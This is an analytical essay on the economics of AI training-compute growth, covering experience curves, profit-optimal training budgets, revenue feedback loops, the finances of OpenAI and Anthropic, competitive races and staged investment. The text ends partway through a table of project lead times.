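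### Moore's law and Wright's law

Economists have faced the same problem in explaining why technologies become cheaper. In its general form, Moore's law says that cost falls exponentially with time, whatever anyone does. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, says that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, perhaps because manufacturers learn from experience:

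cost = B × Q^(−w)

Here Q is the total number of units made so far, and B and w are constants. If production grows exponentially, Q = Q₀ × e^(gt), where g is its growth rate and t is time, and substituting this gives

cost = B × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

So cost falls exponentially with time under Wright's law too, at the rate w × g. With w = 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%. If Q doubles every year, the cost falls by 20% a year, and the data fit both laws equally well. The laws' predictions differ only when production growth changes. If Q began to double only every two years, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 11% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 20%.

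Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the two laws on 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted each law to the early years of a series and used it to forecast the later ones. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the values of w were close to those implied by the formula above. Nagy and colleagues concluded that they had too few cases of non-exponential production growth to tell the laws apart. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

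Cause and effect can also run the other way, because lower costs attract more buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, illustrate this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Costs fall at a rate a for reasons unrelated to production, and demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price. If production grows exponentially, an analyst who fits Wright's law will measure

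apparent w = (a + w × d) ÷ (a × ε + d)

where w on the right is the true effect of experience and ε is the elasticity of demand. Suppose that experience has no effect at all, so the true w is 0, and that a is 10% a year, d is 5% and ε is 1. The apparent w is then 0.67, and each doubling of production seems to cut costs by 37%.

Lafond and colleagues looked for a period when price had little influence on demand and production did not grow exponentially. They chose American military production in the Second World War, which rose and fell with the needs of the battlefield. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

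They estimated the effects of experience and of time together in three sets of data. The trend over time, which they treated as unrelated to experience, accounted for 33% of the fall in labour per unit across 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles, 60% of the fall in unit cost across 523 military products, and 54% of the fall in an index of contract prices. They concluded that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

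The split is approximate because the researchers had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war, and other plausible assumptions raise the share of outside progress to as much as 70%. They also had no product-level data on research spending. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when they allowed each branch of the military its own time trend. Still, the study could separate experience from outside progress much better than peacetime data would allow, because the war changed production for reasons that had little to do with cost.

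AI chips present the same difficulty. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If both rates had held for long enough, Wright's law with w = 0.44 would fit as well as Moore's law. Under Wright's law, lower spending on AI would have slowed the improvement in price-performance, so that improvement would be partly a result of the growth in compute as well as a cause of it.

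### A causal diagram

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, represent AI progress as a diagram in which an arrow means that one variable helps to produce another. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the second variable when the first rises by 1%. Their baseline model takes training compute as given. A similar diagram can include the likely causes of its growth:

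```
   +------------------ revenue and funding <------------------+
   |                                                          |
   v                                                          |
spending ---> compute stock ---> training compute ---> model capability
   |                ^    |                                    ^
   |                |    +---> experiments ---> algorithms ---+
   v                |
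price-performance --+
```

The middle row resembles the breakdowns, in that spending pays for chips, which make larger runs possible. The breakdowns omit the other arrows. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, so a correlation between a company's revenue and its compute does not show which caused the other. Spending can also improve price-performance over time, as manufacturers gain experience, but worsen it in the short run, when supply is tight. Experiments use chips that could have gone to a training run, but they also lead to better algorithms, which may make the next run more attractive to fund.

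Some causes lie outside the loops. Companies may spend because they expect future profits or fear a rival, long before any revenue arrives. Shortages of chips or electricity can reduce how much compute the same spending adds to the stock.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. If the loop through revenue and funding has a strength of 0.5, a 10% increase in training compute eventually leads to a further 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on, for a total increase of about 20%. A loop this weak doubles the effect of an outside push but cannot keep training compute growing without new ones. The breakdowns contain no elasticities, so we cannot use them to tell whether growth sustains itself or depends on outside pushes. To estimate the elasticities, we need episodes in which something outside the diagram changed one of the variables,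 as the war changed military production.

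## Why would a company seeking profit keep scaling up?

A company seeking profit will make a larger training run if it expects the better model to add more revenue than the run costs. Neural scaling laws let it estimate how good the model will be before it pays for the run. They also imply diminishing returns, because each further improvement takes more compute than the last. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), halving a model's error under the Chinchilla formula takes about 90 times the training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes 2.8 years. Spending on training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a run would cost 33 times as much by then.

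### Steady gains alone do not justify a growing budget

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrates such returns in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

Suppose each extra 20 percentage points are worth $1 billion to the company. Its best budget is then $1 billion ÷ ln 10, or $434 million. Beyond that, another dollar spent on training brings in less than a dollar. If the price of chips halves, the same budget buys a better model, but the best budget is still $434 million, because another 20 points still require ten times the spending.

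If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of value, a company can justify a large training budget but has no reason to keep increasing it. For the budget to grow, a model's value has to rise faster than the logarithm of its compute, or the market has to expand for some other reason.

### A theory of the most profitable run

Hao and Merrill (2026) turned this into a full economic model in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. In it, a monopolist trains one language model and sells the tokens it produces. The company chooses the number of parameters (n), the number of training tokens (d), and the number of tokens it sells (t).

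They begin with an inverse demand function, which gives the price at which customers will buy a given quantity:

p = ω × f(q) − δ × t

Here p is the price per token and q is the quality of the language model. The constant ω sets how much customers are willing to pay, and δ sets how fast the price falls as the company sells more. The function f converts quality into willingness to pay.

To find f, Hao and Merrill assume that each customer needs some minimum quality before the language model is of any use. A lawyer may need a more reliable one than a student does. As quality rises, it passes more of these thresholds. The number of thresholds near a quality level q is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ), so the exponent γ (gamma) determines how quickly new uses run out. Adding up the thresholds gives

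f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) ÷ γ

or ln q when γ is 0. The table shows f for three successive doublings of quality, starting from q = 1, where f is 0.

| γ | f(q) | q = 2 | q = 4 | q = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | q − 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| −0.5 | 2(√q − 1) | 0.83 | 2.00 | 3.66 |
| 0 | ln q | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 1 − 1/q | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

At γ = −1, willingness to pay rises in a straight line with quality. At γ = 0, every doubling of quality adds the same amount to willingness to pay, and above 0, willingness to pay has a ceiling. Hao and Merrill assume that γ is never below −1, which rules out increasing returns to quality. They treat 0 as a reasonable default but are very unsure of it.

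Quality depends on parameters and data:

q = min(a × n^α, b × d^β)

The constants a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses parameters and data. The function "min" takes the smaller of the two terms, so extra parameters are useless without extra data. In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, more of one can partly make up for less of the other. The exponents α and β are both about 0.3, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes 100 times the compute, doubles the quality.

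The company's profit is its revenue minus the cost of training and the cost of serving customers:

profit = t × p − 6nd/H − 2nt/H

H is price-performance, in FLOP per dollar. Training takes 6nd FLOP, and producing a token takes 2n. For any given language model, the company earns most by selling half the number of tokens that would push the price down to the cost of serving. Its profit before training costs, G, is then

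G = (ω × f(q) − 2n/H)² ÷ 4δ

It remains to choose n and d so that G minus the cost of training is as large as possible.

### When compute is the limit, and when data is

If data is plentiful, the company increases parameters and data together, because any excess of one is wasted. Hao and Merrill could not solve for the best size exactly, so they derived upper limits on it. With α at 0.3, they found that optimal training spending rises no faster than H^1.86 when γ is −1, and no faster than H when γ is 0.

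The result reverses when the company has already used all the data it can get. If D is the available number of tokens, and α and β are equal, the best number of parameters is

n = (b/a)^(1/α) × D

Price-performance does not appear in this formula, so the company trains the same language model whatever chips cost. Its training spending, 6nD/H, therefore falls as chips improve. If price-performance rises 1.37-fold a year, spending falls by 27% a year and training compute does not grow. Doubling the data quadruples both spending and compute. For compute to grow fivefold a year without better algorithms, the supply of data would have to grow √5-fold, or about 2.2-fold, a year.

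Better use of data also raises spending in this case, because the same text can then support a larger language model, while better use of parameters lowers spending.

The "min" function makes these results more clear-cut than they would be in practice. Under the Chinchilla formula, a company short of data could still improve its language model somewhat by adding parameters, and it would have more reason to do so if chips became cheaper.

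### Comparing the theory with actual growth

Hao and Merrill compared their upper limits with growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard in May 2026. Training compute was growing fivefold a year, price-performance 1.37-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. They split the efficiency gain equally between a and b, so each grew by a factor of √3 a year.

They report that optimal spending could grow up to 7.59-fold a year at γ = −1, although their formula gives 8.6 when α is 0.3. At γ = 0 the limit is 4.11-fold, and they conclude that actual growth is too fast to be profitable. Actual growth fits their theory only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, which means that willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

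One problem with this comparison is that the formula gives spending in dollars, while the fivefold growth is in FLOP. Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which is less than 4.11, so γ = 0 would pass the test. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, gives similar rates for total compute spending, with fourfold growth a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

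But passing it would not mean much, because growth below an upper limit can still be far above the optimum. The limits also contradict each other. As γ approaches 0 from below, the formula for negative values approaches 1.37-fold growth, but the formula for γ = 0 gives 4.11-fold. A tiny change in customers' tastes cannot change the most profitable budget that much.

The proof also has a gap, because it works only for positive γ. When γ is negative, one term changes sign and the inequality no longer restricts the size of the language model. The break-even value of γ is −0.77, so the proof does not cover it.

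### Solving for the best budget directly

The theory leaves out the cost of serving customers, which makes the problem easy to solve. Within the theory, this omission matters less over time because better chips lower serving costs relative to the price of a token. In practice, serving users takes a large part of a company's computing, so the results are approximate.

With parameters and data in balance and α equal to β, quality equals both a × n^α and b × d^α. Multiplying the two gives q² = ab × (nd)^α. Training compute, C, is 6nd, so

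q = √(ab) × (C/6)^(α/2)

When γ is between −1 and 0 and quality is high, f(q) is roughly proportional to q^|γ|. Profit before training costs, G, depends on the square of f, so it is proportional to C^(α|γ|). An extra 1% of training compute therefore raises G by α|γ|%.

Suppose that α|γ| is 0.24. If training costs less than 24% of G, another 1% of compute brings in more than it costs. If training costs more than 24%, the company should cut back. The best training budget, S, is therefore

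S = α|γ| × G

At γ = 0, the same calculation gives S = α × (ω²/4δ) × ln q. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the budget rises by roughly the same number of dollars each year, so its percentage growth falls toward zero. When γ is positive, the best budget eventually shrinks. At γ = 1, with algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year and price-performance growing 1.37-fold, the best budget would fall by about 17% a year.

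Only a negative γ can produce steady exponential growth. The growth rate follows from the fact that a dollar of training buys H operations, and better algorithms multiply the effect of each operation. With A for algorithmic efficiency,

S is proportional to (A × H)^(α|γ| ÷ (1 − α|γ|))

If a and b each grow by √3 a year, as Hao and Merrill assumed, this formula matches 3.5-fold growth in spending when γ is about −0.80. That is close to their −0.77, but only because the effects of two of their choices, using FLOP instead of dollars and upper limits instead of the optimum, nearly cancelled out.

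### How fast do algorithms improve?

The assumption that a and b each grow by a factor of √3 a year is also wrong. Threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency means that a developer needs a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same performance. In the theory, that saving equals (ab)^(1/α). With α = 0.3, the assumed growth triples the quality term and gives a saving of 3^(1/0.3), or about 39-fold a year. For a threefold saving, a and b should each grow by only 18% a year.

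With that correction, training spending grows only 1.8-fold a year under the most permissive version of the theory, γ = −1. Matching 3.5-fold growth needs a γ of about −1.6, which Hao and Merrill exclude. Even the slower growth of 2.4-fold a year in estimates up to 2023 would need a γ of about −1.3.

But algorithms may be improving faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The table shows what each rate would imply, assuming α is 0.3 and price-performance grows 1.37-fold a year.

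| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Source of the rate | γ needed for 3.5-fold growth in spending | Training budget as a share of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Hao and Merrill's stated figure | −1.6 | 47% |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | −1.1 | 32% |
| 16× | MIRI, low end | −1.0 | 29% |
| 39× | implied by Hao and Merrill's a and b | −0.8 | 24% |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | −0.7 | 22% |

Using Epoch AI's newer figure for price-performance, 1.49-fold a year, changes γ by no more than about 0.05. The choice of α matters more. Hao and Merrill list published fits for α ranging from 0.18 to 0.37. At 0.37, the tenfold rate requires a γ of only about −0.9, which is within their limits, but the threefold rate still requires −1.3.

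MIRI's rates are probably too high for this purpose. They measure how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. A developer can reach that level by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation does little for a company trying to build the best model in the world.

Some of the measured algorithmic progress may also be a result of scaling. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer who kept using the same Transformer on larger runs would therefore appear to be finding better algorithms. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below a frontier run, so it is uncertain how far this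 pattern extends. If it does extend, it weakens the case for treating algorithmic progress as an outside cause of growth, but larger runs also gain more from scale.

### Do better algorithms raise or lower spending?

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, then built a reasoning model, R1, on top of it. In January 2025 many commentators expected better algorithms to reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

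Amodei argued that companies would spend more, putting the savings from efficiency improvements into larger training runs, because a smarter model is worth so much. In his view, only the money they have limits them. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds such improvements, most of them equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute, some about 2 times, and a few about 10 times. As the head of a company that spends heavily on training, he had an interest in this view.

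Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* distinguishes two effects of a better algorithm. The access effect lets more developers reach a level of capability that others have already reached. The performance effect lets the leaders get more from their largest runs, which makes those runs more attractive. Epoch AI expected a strong performance effect from DeepSeek's main innovations in V3 because they should also work at larger scales.

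The essay also points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving. This shows that efficiency gains did not stop spending from growing, but not that they caused the growth.

In Hao and Merrill's theory, the effect of better algorithms on training spending depends on γ. When γ is negative, better algorithms raise the best training budget by the same proportion as an equal improvement in price-performance. It makes no difference whether they use parameters or data more efficiently, because only the product ab matters. Better use of parameters alone does not lower spending in the direct solution, although Hao and Merrill's upper limits had suggested it would. When γ is positive, better algorithms reduce spending in the long run, because customers already have most of what they want.

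Epoch AI gives the history of computers as an example of such a change. American spending on computing infrastructure rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, while computing became vastly cheaper. Prices kept falling after 2000, but spending fell as a share of GDP, possibly because most people who wanted a computer had one by then.

The theory also implies that cheaper chips raise spending, because the price elasticity of demand for training compute is 1 ÷ (1 − α|γ|), or between 1.3 and 1.9 for the values in the table. If price-performance had not improved at all, training compute would have grown about 2.6- to 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold. These figures assume that the theory is right and that γ has whatever value fits the trend, so they can't replace evidence from an actual slowdown.

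### How much is a better model worth?

No one has measured γ, and people in the industry disagree widely about the value of better models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also claimed that linear increases in intelligence have "super-exponential" value, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

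If intelligence is the logarithm of resources to base 10, each extra unit takes ten times the resources. If each unit doubles the model's value, value grows exponentially with intelligence but much more slowly than cost, so there is a limit to the most profitable budget. In Hao and Merrill's terms, this is the case at γ = −1, where ten times the compute doubles profit before training costs. The limit disappears only if each unit multiplies value by ten or more, which requires a γ of −3.3 or lower.

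Super-exponential value would eventually pass that threshold, because the multiple keeps rising. A company would then want to spend as much as it could raise. But Altman offers no measurements to support the claim, and his company depends on investors believing it.

The main reason to expect AI to be very valuable is that it could replace human labour. Epoch AI notes that wages make up about 60% of American GDP and spending on all computing hardware about 0.6%. If AI could do every job, businesses would have reason to spend about as much on compute as they now spend on wages, or roughly 100 times the present share. That increase is still finite, and spending that grows 3.5-fold a year would complete it in less than four years, though the economy itself might be growing much faster by then.

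Others expect further improvements in models to add much less value. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an online essay, argues that better models often will not be worth a higher price, because firms will prefer to pay much less for slightly less intelligence. If so, a company with the best model would have trouble earning back the cost of its largest training run.

Fogelson and colleagues show that both views can be right about the same model, depending on the customer. They describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. Once nearly every batch is correct, a better model is worth little to this engineer. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible at an acceptable error rate, and keeps benefiting from larger models.

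A customer might also value reliability in "nines", paying as much to go from 99% to 99.9% as from 90% to 99%. Since quality in the theory is the inverse of error, this is the γ = 0 case, where the best training budget grows only slowly. Exponential growth in spending would require customers as a whole to value each further nine more than the one before.

### What the theory leaves out

Hao and Merrill hold ω and δ fixed, so the market for a language model of a given quality never grows. In practice, people take time to discover uses for a new technology and to reorganise their work around it. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and γ is −1, the profit available at a given quality would have to rise by about 57% a year for training spending to grow 3.5-fold, but customers would not have to value quality more than the theory allows.

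They also assume a monopoly, although several companies sell frontier models and free ones are often less than a year behind. A rival's cheaper model limits what customers will pay, which lowers the return on training. But a company that stops scaling may lose its existing customers, so it may pay for a larger run just to keep them. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) analyses how a company with the leading model should price it when free alternatives exist. It finds that competition changes both how much computing each customer gets and how many customers the company serves. These results are about selling computing to users, and don't settle which of the two effects on training is larger.

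A better model can also speed up the company's research on the next one. The value of a training run then includes the better algorithms that follow from it, so the best budget is higher than α|γ| × G. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such feedback loops are not yet strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI could become better at AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Companies would then have a reason to scale up that does not depend on what customers will pay.

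Finally, the theory assumes that a company trains a model, sells its tokens and collects the profit at the same time. Real companies commit the money long before they know what a model will earn. Tunguz, in *Revenue per megawatt*, reports that Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue in 2024, so it had no profit to spend on training. He also quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who says that Anthropic's revenue has since reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. Patel says the company can now spend all of that profit on training. Under the theory, the best share to spend would be at most 30%, with α at 0.3 and γ no lower than −1. A company might still sensibly spend all of its profit, and borrow more, if it expects a much larger market by the time the next model is ready.

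## What pays for the growth, and what sets its pace?

AI companies pay for computing with revenue from their current models and with money from investors who expect later models to earn more. Better models attract more of both, so growth in compute may partly pay for further growth. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. Other explanations for the pace are competition between companies, competition between governments, or everyone planning around a trend they expect to continue.

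### The revenue loop

Training compute increases capability, capability increases revenue, and revenue funds more compute. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities of its links, as in the causal diagram.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that models trained with ten times the compute score about 15 points higher, so 10% more compute adds about 0.6 points. Suppose each point raises a company's revenue by 8%, and the company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips. Then 10% more compute raises revenue and chip purchases by about 5%, and the strength of the loop is 5% ÷ 10%, or 0.5.

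At that strength, a company with four times the compute buys chips only twice as fast, so its percentage growth is half as high. In the table, training compute starts out growing at a rate of fivefold a year, and only the loop drives it.

| Strength of the loop | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 5 | Total growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3× | 1.4× | 25× |
| 0.8 | 4.0× | 1.9× | 120× |
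| 1 | 5× | 5× | 3,125× |
| 1.1 | 5.8× | 410× | 12 million× |

The loop produces steady growth only if its strength is exactly 1, so if it were acting alone, the steadiness of the actual trend would be a strange coincidence.

But chips and algorithms also improve, and with their help a weaker loop can produce steady growth. Call the strength of the loop k. Better algorithms raise revenue in the same way as more compute, and better price-performance makes the revenue go further. When growth is steady,

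growth of training compute = (growth of price-performance + k × growth of algorithmic efficiency) ÷ (1 − k)

where each growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, fivefold growth in training compute requires a k of about 0.47. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold, it requires about 0.33. Hao and Merrill's theory gave nearly the same numbers as the best share of profit to spend on training, because that share also equals the percentage by which income rises with 1% more compute.

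A loop of this strength could explain why growth has been steady, if chips and algorithms kept improving at steady rates. To test this explanation, we would need to measure k without using data on compute growth.

### Which elasticities are missing?

The link from compute to capability is the best measured, but larger models tend to be newer, so better algorithms may account for part of the 15 points.

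Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on how much a better model raises revenue or economic output. In a survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The loop through the whole economy therefore still looks weak, but Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop is already operating for a single AI company.

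They list three more elasticities that a full model would need: the effect of data on capability, the effect of experimental compute on algorithms, and the effect on algorithms of compute used to run AI researchers. They also assume, without measuring it, that compute purchases rise in proportion to revenue. There is also no credible estimate of how a better model changes what a company pays to borrow or to sell shares.

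A crude calculation shows how uncertain the loop's strength is. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about 50-fold, from around $0.9 billion at the start of 2025 to the $47 billion that Fortune (2026) reports for May 2026. Revenue therefore grew 28% for each point gained, which implies a loop strength of 1.6. OpenAI's revenue has grown only about threefold a year. If its models gained 12 points a year, the strength would be 0.6.

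Both figures are based on the assumption that better models caused all the growth in revenue. Some of that growth must have come from new products, from customers who were slow to adopt older models, and from customers who switched from a rival, so the true strength could be lower than either figure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). The company expects about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027 (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $10 billion and had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion.

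Anthropic has overtaken it. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

The two companies' spending on compute differs even more. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It has committed to pay about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, according to its final prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

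| Company and period | Revenue | Spending on compute | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16 billion | $1.22 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (expected) | $35 billion | $50 billion | $1.43 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| Anthropic, year from October 2026 | $67.8 billion, at the third-quarter rate | $70.7 billion, committed | $1.04 |

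In 2024 Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue. Its revenue has since grown much faster than its compute spending, while OpenAI's revenue has grown more slowly than its compute spending.

### Does the money follow revenue or run ahead of it?

OpenAI expects its cash spending to exceed its revenue by $45 billion in 2026, a gap about 80% larger than it had forecast. Adding that gap to its revenue gives total cash spending of roughly $80 billion, of which 56% has to come from investors or savings. For 2027 it forecasts a gap of $40 billion and much higher revenue, which would reduce that share to 28%.

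OpenAI's longer plans depend on revenue it does not yet have. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend around $600 billion on compute, and in July it raised that to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Over the same months its projected cash burn fell to $278 billion, so it must have raised its revenue forecast, cut other planned costs, or both.

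Anthropic hurried to find chips in 2026 after its annualised revenue jumped from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. It agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Anthropic names this as a main reason its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

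This is good evidence that higher revenue leads a company to acquire more compute. It is weaker evidence about training compute, because Anthropic may have used most of the extra chips to serve its new customers.

Anthropic's commitments total about $900.9 billion, or more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although Rijo describes them as spread over the next two decades. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that the company largely cannot cancel its computing contracts. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

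Anthropic has a large reserve of money from investors. It had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November it sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public. It also arranged to sell another $26 billion of shares to seven companies that make chips or sell computing, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. Anthropic will probably spend some of that money on orders from those companies.

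Expected revenue therefore matters at both companies, and expectations can change quickly. Anthropic's market value was about $2.0 trillion at its first public trade and $1.4 trillion two weeks later.

### Are companies racing each other?

A company that fears falling behind may spend more than its own revenue forecasts justify. Economists often model such a race as a contest, in a form that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each company's chance of winning a prize equals its share of what all the companies spend. If the prize is worth V and there are n equal companies, each does best by spending

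V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

Two companies competing for a $100 billion prize would spend $25 billion each, and five would spend $16 billion each. Total spending rises from $50 billion to $80 billion, but each company spends less. The largest training run depends on one company's budget, so more rivals could make it smaller.

Under the formula, spending rises 3.5-fold a year only if the prize does. A contest can therefore explain why companies spend a lot, but explaining the growth also requires a reason for the prize to keep rising, such as growing expectations of what AI will earn.

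In Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races, each side increases its spending every year by a multiple, *a*, of what the other side spends, and reduces it by a multiple, *b*, of its own spending because of the cost. If two sides spend equal amounts, their spending grows exponentially at the rate *a* − *b*. To match 3.5-fold yearly growth, *a* − *b* has to be 1.25 a year, but there seem to be no independent estimates of *a* or *b* for AI companies. With *n* equal sides, the rate becomes (*n* − 1) × *a* − *b*, so new rivals should speed up the growth. Anthropic and xAI have joined the race since 2020, but the growth of training compute has not visibly accelerated.

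There is some direct evidence that AI companies are racing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its AI systems take over the work of improving AI. But companies that sell shares have to warn buyers of what might go wrong, so this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

Other behaviour does not look like a race for compute. xAI rented its first large data centre to a direct competitor, though it was expanding its second at the time. Dario Amodei told Fortune that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. He said this when OpenAI was ahead in both, but Anthropic's lower spending per dollar of revenue in early 2026 is consistent with that preference.

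### Are governments driving it?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so at least one government regards AI compute as strategically important. A government might also speed up construction by granting permits or supplying electricity.

But most of the money comes from private sources. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute with money from customers, shareholders and suppliers. In 2025, Epoch AI discussed an "AI Manhattan Project" as a hypothetical way to build faster. Training compute began growing four to five times a year around 2010, more than a decade before the export controls.

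Formal work on this kind of rivalry does little to explain the growth rate of training compute. Clancy and Naugle's model of competition between countries takes that rate as an input. Rivalry between states may become a more important cause of growth if governments start paying for the largest clusters.

### Can belief in a trend keep it going?

A shared forecast can help to fulfil itself. If chipmakers expect AI companies to want several times as much compute next year, they prepare to make more chips. AI companies that expect those chips to be available can then plan larger training runs. The semiconductor industry used Moore's law in this way for decades, drawing up roadmaps to tell equipment makers when each new generation of chips should be ready.

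The long contracts of 2026 suggest that something similar is happening in AI. Anthropic has promised to pay for computing capacity many years before it can know what its future models will earn, and its suppliers are investing in Anthropic.

The history of the trend is evidence that belief in it isn't the main cause of the growth rate. Training compute was already growing by a factor of four to five a year before anyone published a trend. The trend OpenAI published in 2018 showed 11-fold growth a year. If people had built what it predicted, growth should have stayed near that rate, but it fell by more than half.

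Companies also change their plans too often to be following a fixed path. OpenAI raised its compute plan by 43% in five months, and not all of its investors have shared its optimism. In December 2026 it was still trying to complete a funding round it had already cut to $20 billion. Belief probably affects how early companies and suppliers commit their money, but it does not explain why the rate is fivefold rather than twofold or tenfold.

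### Why does nobody invest $25 trillion at once?

If AI could soon do most human work, a far larger investment than today's might already be worthwhile. In GATE, an economic model of AI automation that Epoch AI released in 2025, the best immediate investment is about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's yearly output. By comparison, total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year.

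Epoch AI itself called this prediction dubious. One reason is that investors do not know what they will earn. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

Investors can limit their risk by paying in stages. Suppose a company has a $10 billion cluster and is considering one a thousand times as large, for $10 trillion. It could first build a $100 billion cluster and see how much the resulting models earn, then do the same with a $1 trillion cluster before building the largest. If the first step fails, the company loses at most $100 billion, or 1% of what it would have risked by building the largest cluster immediately. If every step succeeds, it spends $11.1 trillion in total, about 11% more, and reaches its goal years later.

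When investors fund in stages, spending rises in steps, and the length of each step limits how fast spending can grow. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year rises tenfold in about 22 months. If investors waited two to three years to see results from each tenfold step before funding the next, spending could grow only 2.2- to 3.2-fold a year.

### Larger projects take longer

Epoch AI also argues that these steps are getting longer. It estimated the lead time, the delay between planning new capacity and using it, for projects of different sizes.

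| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
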